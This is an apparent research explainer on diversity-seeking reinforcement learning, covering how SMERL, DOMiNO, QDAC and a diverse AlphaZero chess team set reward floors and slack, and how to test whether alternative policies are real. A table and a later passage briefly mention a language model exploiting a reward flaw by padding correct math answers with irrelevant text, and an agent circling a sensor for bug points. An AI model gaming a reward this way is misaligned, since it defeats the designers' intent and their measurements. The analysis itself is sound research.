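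Discounting also changes the percentage. Suppose a walker can earn the same reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode, with γ = 0.99. If it falls halfway and earns nothing more, it loses half its raw return but less than 1 percent of its discounted return from the start, so it would easily meet α = 0.9 on the discounted measure. Kumar and colleagues define their constraint with discounted return, but their algorithm adds up raw rewards to decide whether an episode earns the bonus, which is safer in this case. Zahavy and colleagues use the average reward per step in their main experiments.

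### Negative returns and SMERL's slack

SMERL's absolute slack should avoid the problem with using α when returns are negative, but Kumar and colleagues set the slack to 0.1·R_SAC, where R_SAC is the return of their SAC baseline. On HalfCheetah-Goal, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, so both R_SAC and the slack are negative.

Suppose R_SAC were −72.3, the return of SMERL's best cheetah policy. The slack ε, at 10 percent of R_SAC, would be −7.23, and the floor would be −72.3 + 7.23, or about −65.1. A policy would then have to beat the baseline by 10 percent to earn any bonus. Kumar and colleagues require ε to be positive, but their formula makes it negative whenever R_SAC is negative.

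They may have used the absolute value of the return instead. The best evidence is the moving-point task, where the reward is also minus the distance and the slack is given as 0.05·R_SAC. A straight line is the best route there, so a policy on a curved path earns less than a good baseline. With a negative slack, such a policy would get no bonus for keeping to its own path. The policies for six codes still took visibly different paths, so the floor was probably below the baseline's return, unless the baseline was poor.

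For the cheetah, the returns don't settle the question. The formula as written would have allowed a bonus at −72.3 only if the baseline scored −80.3 or worse. A third way to define the floor starts from a simple policy with return v₀, such as one that does nothing, and requires a share of the improvement over it:

$$\text{floor}=v_0+\alpha\,(v^{*}-v_0)$$

A cheetah that never moves stays 3 units from the goal for 500 steps and scores −1,500. The table uses −72.3 as the best return and shows how many of SMERL's five listed policies would meet each definition.

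| Meaning of "within 10 percent" | Floor | Policies at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as written | −65.1 | 0 |
| 10 percent of the size of the return | −79.5 | 2 |
| 10 percent of the range from doing nothing to the best | −215.1 | 5 |

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policies pass under the third definition. In the walking example, if doing nothing earns 0, the floor is 90, and adding 100 points to every return raises it to 190. But a very bad starting point makes the floor lenient. With a floor of −215, a cheetah could accumulate three times the distance penalty of the best one and still pass.

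The sign of the return also affects how to interpret SMERL's tuning. Kumar and colleagues tried slacks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times R_SAC on the cheetah and found 0.1 the most robust. If they used the return's absolute value, the tightest slack worked best. But if they used the formula as written, a larger fraction raised the floor, because the return was negative. With a baseline of −72.3, a fraction of 0.3 would put the floor at about −50.6, far above any of the listed returns, so the bonus would probably never have switched on.

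DOMiNO doesn't escape the problem. Grillotti and colleagues, who reimplemented it, note that its rule assumes a positive return for the first policy.

### A baseline that is too low or too high

Suppose the best possible return is 100 but the policy trained on reward alone gets stuck at 70. With α = 0.9, the minimum allowed return is 63, so every policy can meet the constraint and still fall 37 points short of the optimum.

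The diversity bonus may push one of the other policies out of the local optimum, to a return of 95. DOMiNO's floor would stay at 63 because it depends only on the first policy. If the floor followed the best policy in the set, it would jump to 85.5. This change had little effect in Zahavy and colleagues' tests, which they attribute to the first policy being the best one most of the time. That explanation applies only where training on reward alone doesn't get stuck. Where it does, a sudden jump in the floor could leave the remaining policies below it, and the multiplier would then push them to improve the task reward, possibly back toward 70.

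A baseline can also be too high. Kumar and colleagues describe theirs in one place as the maximum return of the trained SAC agent and in another as its final performance, from a single seed. If an agent's episodes average 95 with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of 20 episodes will typically be about 104. Using that maximum as the baseline and allowing a 10 percent loss puts the floor at about 94. The agent that set the baseline would then fall below the floor in about four episodes out of ten.

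### Average return and single episodes

A constraint on average return also allows policies that sometimes fail completely. If the best policy always earns 100, then a policy that always earns 90 and a policy that earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other both average 90, which meets α = 0.9. The two may be equally good for a game, but the second is worse for a robot that breaks when it falls.

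SMERL tests each episode separately, but this doesn't exclude the unreliable policy either, because a failure loses the bonus for that episode only. On the walker, a policy that the discriminator recognizes perfectly but that fails one episode in ten would average up to about 2,900 points of bonus and 805 of task reward. A reliable policy that the discriminator can't recognize would get 894 in total.

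A direct way to rule out frequent failures is to limit their probability:

$$\Pr\left(R\ge \text{floor}\right)\ \ge\ 1-p$$

where R is the return of one episode and p is the share of failures the designer will accept. A Lagrange multiplier can handle this as an ordinary constraint on an average if each episode earns an extra reward of 1 when its total reaches the floor and 0 otherwise. That reward arrives only at the end, so it is harder to learn from, and the policy may need to know its running total to act on it. Checking the result also takes many trials. Even 100 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

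### Which of the four landmarks survive

The hard version of Zhou and colleagues' landmark task has four solutions, with rewards of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With α = 0.9, a policy must earn at least 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so only the two best solutions qualify. The policy that goes to the 1.2 landmark also falls below this floor if it misses more than 2.5 percent of the time. Keeping all four solutions requires α to be at most 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

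These figures assume that the search has found the landmark worth 1.3, which is the smallest and was reached only by RSPO. If the reward-only policy instead settles on the largest landmark, worth 1, then α = 0.9 gives a floor of 0.9 and all four solutions qualify. A better baseline that reached the 1.3 landmark would raise the floor and exclude two of them.

Whether to exclude the two lower-reward landmarks depends on how the agent will use its policies. An agent that picks one of the four at random each time earns 1.15 on average, compared with 1.25 if it picks only from the two best. An agent that tries each policy once and then keeps the best gives up 0.6 points in total, less than half a percent of the most it could earn in 100 episodes. A strict reward floor therefore helps the first agent but saves the second almost nothing, and it would leave the second without alternatives if something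 blocked the two best landmarks.

For backup policies, the slack should match the reward the agent is likely to lose when the environment changes. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, SMERL can handle a changed environment only if that environment's best policy loses at most ε in the training environment. If the second-best path through the forest earns 15 points less than the best one, an agent with a slack of 10 has no detour. They point out that large obstacles and forces break this condition.

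By this argument a larger slack should make the set more robust, but the smallest slack did best in their own tuning. Apart from the doubt about the sign, the theory assumes enough codes to cover every near-optimal policy. With only five codes, a larger slack may spread them over behaviors that don't help after the change. It can also push good alternatives out of a set of fixed size, as in the walking example, where C displaced B once the floor dropped.

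A strict minimum reward is right when someone has to use a policy without a trial, or when the trial itself does harm. A doctor could not justify trying a treatment policy just because it was different if its expected result was 23 percent worse than that of the best policy. But a low payoff is no reason to exclude a strategy when the purpose is to map the equilibria of a game or to train an agent to play with weak partners.

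### Choosing the floor after training

Grillotti and colleagues avoid choosing a floor before training. QDAC (Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic), the method they had compared with SMERL, learns the best way to carry out every behavior in a given range. The designer picks a few measurements, and a request z is a target for their average. The policy for z then solves

$$\max_{\pi_z}\ v(\pi_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\psi_{\pi_z}-z\rVert\le\eta$$

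where η is a small tolerance. For a two-legged body, z = (0.1, 0.6) means that the first foot touches the ground 10 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The result is a return for each requested behavior, so a user can apply a floor of 90 percent, look at what remains, and change it to 80 without training again.

QDAC trains two predictors, one for future reward and one for future features. A multiplier between 0 and 1 shifts the policy toward matching z when the predicted average features are too far from it, and toward reward when they are close enough. Predicting the average is essential because penalizing the distance from z at every step would favor extremes. A foot with a target of 0.6 would be penalized 0.4 when it touched the ground and 0.6 when it didn't, so the best choice would be never to lift it. Versions of QDAC without the feature predictor learned only such extremes,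 with each foot always or never on the ground.

Grillotti and colleagues tested QDAC on six movement tasks with a walker, an ant and a simulated human, using ten million steps per run. In their main comparison, with evolutionary methods and simplified versions of QDAC, they report 15 percent more diverse behaviors and 38 percent higher performance. The performance score sums the returns of only those behaviors that the policy carries out closely enough, so part of the 38 percent reflects how many behaviors QDAC could carry out. PPGA, one of the evolutionary methods, matched QDAC's performance score with higher returns on fewer behaviors.

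QDAC also learned behaviors that any floor on reward would exclude. The ant was rewarded for moving forward, but it was asked to move at speeds of up to 5 meters per second in every direction, and it learned to run backward too.

DOMiNO and SMERL don't aim at requested behaviors, so Grillotti and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. In an appendix, they compare QDAC on the same six tasks with collections of the policies that DOMiNO and SMERL passed through during training. Their main test of the two methods uses five changed tasks. DOMiNO had ten policies and α = 0.9, and SMERL had a slack of 10 percent of a SAC baseline. The results on the changed tasks, which are mostly in graphs, were mixed:

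- With the left knee motor completely dead, the simulated human still earned more than 5,000 under QDAC, though PPGA did better on this test overall.
- When gravity changed, QDAC did not adapt. A version that practices inside a learned model of the environment did, but DOMiNO and PPGA were slightly better.
- The version with the learned model cleared higher hurdles than any other method.
- An ant that had to get around a wall did best with QDAC's behaviors, which a second controller learned to combine.

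The comparison somewhat favors QDAC. For the first three tests and a fourth with altered friction, each method tried all its behaviors in the changed environment and kept the best. That gave DOMiNO ten attempts and QDAC presumably many more. A fairer test would give every method the same number of trials. SMERL's bonus weight is also unclear, since Grillotti and colleagues give it as 2 in their description and 10 in their settings, and SMERL is sensitive to it.

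QDAC wastes training time on behaviors that nobody would use. Its tests used one to four measurements, and the number of possible requests grows quickly with each added measurement.

### A procedure for setting the slack

A designer who has to set a floor before training can make the choice less arbitrary with a few preliminary runs:

1. Measure the noise. Train on reward alone with at least five seeds and evaluate each policy on fresh episodes. If the averages are 94, 96, 99, 100 and 101, their standard deviation is about 3, and a slack of 1 or 2 points would be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs.
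2. Fix the units. State the slack in points, or as a share of the range between a do-nothing policy and the best one. If occasional failures matter, set a limit on them as well.
3. Sweep the slack, for example over 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, with several seeds at each value. Include the strictest and loosest values that would be acceptable, because a best result at the end of the range, like SMERL's, leaves open whether a value outside it would do better.
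4. Plot return against difference, showing the worst policy in each set as well as the average. More slack may not bring more difference, as DOMiNO's "half walking" figures showed.
5. Test each set on changes that played no part in the tuning, alongside an equal number of policies trained on reward alone and with the same number of trials.

The shape of the plot can help in choosing α. In the landmark task, the number of solutions above the floor rises in steps, from one to two at α = 0.92, to three at 0.85 and to four at 0.77. It makes sense to set α just below one of these values, because lowering it further gives up reward without adding a solution until the next step. Gaits usually change gradually, so the plot for a walker may have no such steps, and the choice then depends on the test on new changes.

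For that test, the designer should set aside two groups of changes, such as friction and obstacles for choosing the slack and motor failures for the final report. Zahavy and colleagues chose settings using only the unchanged task, which protects the final result from tuning, but a setting that works well before a change may not be the best one after it. With a separate group for tuning, the designer can choose the smallest slack whose result is within the noise of the best. For example, if the average return after a change is 62 with a slack of 10, 70 with 20 and 71 with 40, and the standard error is 3, the designer would choose 20.

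## When the difference found is not a real alternative

A floor on return limits how much reward a policy can lose, but it doesn't ensure that the policy differs in a useful way. The experiments described so far show six main reasons why a search for different policies can fail to find a useful alternative.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | The measure counts differences that have no bearing on the task | *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* found that training for varied mathematical solutions mostly produced versions of the same approach |
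| Slack spent on useless behavior | A policy becomes different by doing part of the task badly | Zahavy and colleagues found that DOMiNO's policies ended up almost exactly at the reward floor |
| Sabotage | A policy plays badly with any unfamiliar partner | Cui and colleagues counted up to 2.36 sabotages per game in Hanabi |
| Saturated measure | Almost any set of policies gets close to the highest score | Plain restarts in StarCraft scored 0.981 out of 1, though Zhou and colleagues saw only one strategy |
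| Bonus that never switches on | No policy reaches the score at which the bonus starts | SMERL learned only uncooperative policies in Monster-Hunt and Escalation |
| Flaw in the reward | A policy that exploits the flaw counts as near-optimal | Chen and colleagues' model added irrelevant text to correct mathematical answers |

When the bonus never switches on, the measured difference is usually low as well, so the failure is visible in the score. The other five causes can still produce a high score.

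Policies can also turn out identical for different reasons. When Zhou and colleagues trained SMERL on the two StarCraft maps, all five codes produced the same strategy on each map. They suspect that the discriminator had trouble inferring the code from such a large game state, and that the code had little influence on the network because the state takes up most of its input. On the simulated human, they suspect that SMERL rarely scored well enough to earn the bonus. Logging the share of episodes that earn the bonus would help tell the two explanations apart.

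A search for different policies can also uncover reward flaws that ordinary training would miss. Suppose a bug in the walking task gives 95 points to an agent that circles a sensor near the start. Ordinary training would normally settle on the direct path, which scores 100. But at α = 0.9 the circling agent is above the floor of 90 and far from the other policies, so the search favors it. If the bug gave 130 points and the first policy found it, the floor would rise to 117 and exclude every policy that walks to the goal.

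### How a useless behavior fits inside the slack

Slack can be wasted even when the reward is correct. Suppose an agent picks one of two policies at random before each episode, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If all episodes have the same length, the agent's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures. Its return and expected features are averaged with the same weights.

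Let V be the best return and v the return of a useless behavior. An agent that gives a share m of its time to the useless behavior, and the rest to the best policy, earns (1 − m)V + mv. Setting this equal to the floor αV gives the largest share the constraint allows:

$$m=\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{V-v}$$

We can add a fifth policy, D, to the four ways of walking to a goal. Under D, the agent lies on the ground and earns 0. The designer calibrated the arm feature for an upright body, and its value is −12 when the agent lies on its arm, so ψ = (0, −12). D alone is far below any sensible floor. But at α = 0.9, m is 0.1, so an agent can follow D in a tenth of its episodes and A in the rest. This mixture earns 90 and has ψ = (0, −1.2).

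The mixture is therefore 1.2 away from A, while A′, which takes the direct path with a raised arm, is only 1.0 away. If the search can choose both policies, it will pick A′ and the mixture, which are 2.2 apart even though both take the direct path whenever they walk.

D wins because moving from A toward D gains 0.12 of distance per point of return lost, compared with 0.098 for the detour B and 0.069 for the wider detour C. A′ gains a full unit of distance per point, but that gain is limited because the agent can at most raise its arm all the time. Adding 100 points to every return would make matters worse, because the allowed share of D would double to 0.2.

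The other formulation, which maximizes reward and requires a minimum difference, has the same weakness. With A as the reference policy and a novelty threshold of 1.02, the search would have chosen C, which earns 85, before D was added. A mixture of A with 8.5 percent of D also meets the threshold and earns 91.5, so the search now chooses that mixture over C, a real second route.

The problem gets worse if the constraint and the features weight time steps differently. Suppose the floor applies to discounted return with γ = 0.99, while ψ is a plain average over 1,000 steps. An agent that earns the same reward at every step could lie down after 230 steps and still keep about 90 percent of its discounted return. It would spend 77 percent of the episode on the ground, and its arm feature would average about −9.2.

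Two fixes work in this example. Limiting the arm feature to between 0 and 1 gives D the same features as A, so mixing in D gains nothing. Averaging the features only over episodes that score above the floor has the same effect, but it fails if the agent lies down for a tenth of every episode.

### Why the search ends at an extreme point

The mixture is a typical solution of the constrained problem. Suppose we fix one policy, with expected features ψ₁, and look for a second policy that maximizes ‖ψ − ψ₁‖² while staying above the floor. In a finite problem, the occupancy measures above the floor form a solid with flat faces, and the squared distance is a convex function on it. Every point in the solid is a weighted average of its corners, so the squared distance at that point is at most the same weighted average of the squared distances at the corners. Some corner is therefore at least as far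 from ψ₁ as any other point.

Some corners are deterministic policies that were already corners before we imposed the floor. The rest appear where the floor cuts an edge between a policy above it and one below it, and these earn exactly αv*. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, the two policies at the ends of an edge differ in only one state. The new corner is then a policy that chooses randomly between their actions in that state, for example between walking and lying down at the start.

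So, apart from ties, the solution is either a deterministic policy or a mixture that uses all the slack. This gives a geometric reason for the returns Zahavy and colleagues observed. Those returns don't show how each policy lost its 10 percent, since a policy can lose reward by standing awkwardly throughout an episode or by lying down for part of it.

The argument can fail with three or more policies, because DOMiNO counts only the distance to the nearest neighbor. If two policies are at 0 and 4 on a line, a third policy between them does best at 2. Neural network training may also stop well short of the best solution, which could be an advantage here.

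DOMiNO's second bonus, which stops at a chosen distance ℓ0, reduces the waste but doesn't ensure that the search finds a useful alternative. Suppose we set ℓ0 to 0.78, the distance between A and B, hoping to get B. An agent that takes the direct path and raises its arm in 78 percent of episodes is just as far from A as B is, and it earns 99.2, compared with 92 for B.

### How features and units decide what counts

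Leaving D and mixtures aside, A and A′ were the most different pair at α = 0.9 because a raised arm added more distance than a detour. If we double the route feature, B moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.5). Its distance from A becomes √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3, while A′ is still 1.0 from A. The search now chooses A and B, which take different routes, although A′ and B would do equally well because they are also 1.3 apart.

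Switching from yards to feet multiplies a length by 3, and multiplying the route feature by more than about 1.44 changes the chosen pair, even though the task and the policies stay the same.

Dividing each feature by its range is a common way to avoid dependence on units, but the result then depends on which behaviors the designer measured. If the range comes from A, A′, B and C, the arm feature spans 1 and the route feature 0.9. B is then 0.83 from A, and A′ still counts as more different at 1.0. Including the useless behavior D widens the arm feature's span to 13, which accidentally makes the route count for more. A′ is then only 0.08 from A, while B is 0.67 away.

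Rescaling the route doesn't deal with D either. With the route doubled, A′ and the mixture containing D are still 2.2 apart, much farther apart than A and B. The designer has to decide both how much each feature should count and what values it can take during a sensible attempt at the task.

### Testing whether an alternative is real

One test is to remove the diversity bonus and continue training each policy on reward alone, for about as long as the first policy took to learn the task. An agent that sometimes lies down would stop doing so, and A′ would lower its arm, so both would become A. The same would happen to any RSPO policy that is only a compromise at the edge of the novelty constraint. The designer should keep a copy of each original policy, because the extra training can destroy a useful policy.

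If the ground between the two routes were open, B would drift back to the direct path, because each slightly narrower detour earns a little more. If a pond lay between them, small changes could not bring B back. B is a good backup in both cases. A policy that drifts back fails the test because it isn't a local optimum, which matters when mapping the strategies of a game but less when preparing for a blocked path. An exploit like the circling agent could pass the test, because moving away from it would lower its reward.

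The spread of returns over episodes can reveal mixtures that an average hides. The mixture with D fails in one episode out of ten, so a sample of ten episodes would contain no failures 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4 percent of the time. If the agent instead lies down for a tenth of every episode, every return is 90 and the spread doesn't reveal the mixture. A plot of reward at each step would still show the gap.

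A third check is to measure difference with features not used in training. For the walker, these could be which parts of the body touch the ground, and for a game, the score with partners from outside the trained pool. These features have to carry separate information, which DOMiNO's learned features do not, because the network computed them from the joint measurements.

Changing the environment tests whether a policy works as a backup. If a tree falls across the direct path, A, A′ and the mixture with D all fail, while B still reaches the goal. The test needs a comparison with an equal number of policies trained on reward alone, as in the procedure for setting the slack.

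Finally, someone should watch the policies. Zhou and colleagues call this the best way they have found to tell strategies apart in StarCraft, and in 2022 they knew of no accepted numerical measure for complex games with several agents. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* likewise judges strategies partly by whether people can see and explain the difference. Viewers can still be misled if they expect to find several strategies. A simple safeguard is to show them pairs of recordings, some from two different policies and some from the same policy, without telling them which pairs are which. If they call many of the same-policy pairs different, their count of strategies is too high.

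### A chess team judged by what it could solve

Chess puzzles provide a test that doesn't depend on a diversity score or a viewer's opinion, because a group of players either solves a puzzle or doesn't. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) built such a group from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores the suggested lines of play.

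AlphaZero plays far better than any human but has blind spots. The mathematician Roger Penrose devised a position in which Black has stronger but awkwardly placed pieces. An experienced player could easily draw as White, but powerful chess programs rated Black as clearly ahead (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.64 percent of a set of 53 such positions and similar puzzles.

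Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start its practice games from these positions, without showing it the solutions. It solved 96.23 percent of the puzzles. They were therefore hard mainly because normal practice games rarely reach similar positions. This suggests that having different players could help, since each would practice in different positions and some might be better prepared for a given puzzle.

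Their team has ten players that share one network, each with its own code. The features are the average positions of the pieces and the right to castle. They left out the move history, whose turn it is and the counter for the fifty-move rule, because these are redundant or change in a predictable way. The bonus is DOMiNO's second one. Each player trains on

$$(1-w)\,r+w\,b$$

where r is the result of the game and b is the bonus.

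Unlike DOMiNO, the team has no multiplier and no floor on return. Its main protection against losing strength is player 0, which has w = 0 and trains only to win. The other nine players share a fixed w. At test time every player searches the position, and a rule uses the results to choose one player. The rule that worked best keeps the players whose estimates of the position are within a small margin of the highest, then picks the one with the lowest estimate to guard against overconfidence.

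The players developed different styles. Player 5 tended to develop a bishop to the side of the board, and player 3 usually castled later than the others. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves when they searched with 400 simulations, the amount used in training. With 100,000 simulations the average fell to 1.65, so part of the variety disappeared with longer search. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety, or that the variety is tied to the search depth used in training.

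For the puzzles, they trained the full-size team once and allowed 100 million simulations per position. Player 0 alone matched or beat AlphaZero on most of the five puzzle sets, although AlphaZero's single player had trained on as many games as the whole team. Choosing a player by the rule added 9.16 percentage points on 200 positions collected by computer chess enthusiasts, but at most 1.67 on any other set. On the Penrose set, the rule lowered the score by 0.61 points, which is within the margin of error.

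The gains were larger, at 2.5 to 15.8 points, when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it. The paper does not make clear whether these are gains over player 0 or over the team's own choice. In either case, players found solutions that the rule failed to pick. Some players also solved two well-known Penrose positions that AlphaZero and other members of the team could not.

The number of puzzles solved by at least one of ten players will rise with the number of attempts, so Zahavy and colleagues also let player 0 search each position repeatedly with different random seeds. On about 500 Lichess puzzles, the diverse team solved more than player 0 did at every group size and search budget tested, with both approaches using the smaller training setup. This control rules out a benefit from extra attempts alone, though player 0's repeated searches may not vary much, because the program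 acts at random mainly when moves are tied.

Separately trained programs are a harder comparison, because three AlphaZero programs together also solved more than one did, without any diversity bonus. Three training runs of the diverse team solved considerably more than those three programs with the same amount of training. But the smaller team has five players, so this compares 15 players with 3, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

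Zahavy and colleagues also ran matches against AlphaZero from 74 openings, each chosen to favor one side so that fewer games would end in a draw. They repeated every opening with 500 random seeds, and each program played both colors. On the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess, a 50-point advantage means an expected score of about 57 percent.

| How the team picks a player | Win rate | Elo advantage over AlphaZero |
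|---|---|---|
| Always player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| By results from the same opening with other seeds | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Best player with hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Player 0 was the strongest overall but wasn't the best in any single opening, which is good evidence that the other players were more than weaker copies of it. The extra 21 points from choosing a player depended on knowing how each player had scored against AlphaZero in the same opening, over hundreds of other games. A team that met a new opponent or a new opening would have no such record. The 29.6 points for player 0 didn't depend on that record. Zahavy and colleagues attribute them to more varied training games, so part of the benefit of training a diverse team may go to a player that earns no diversity bonus.

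Kumar and colleagues left open how many policies a task needs. On the Lichess puzzles, the solve rate kept rising as the team grew, but that result may depend on which puzzles people have chosen to collect. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) aim to produce counterintuitive puzzles by training a generator with rewards based on a chess engine's search statistics. Such puzzles could provide new tests that played no part in designing the team.
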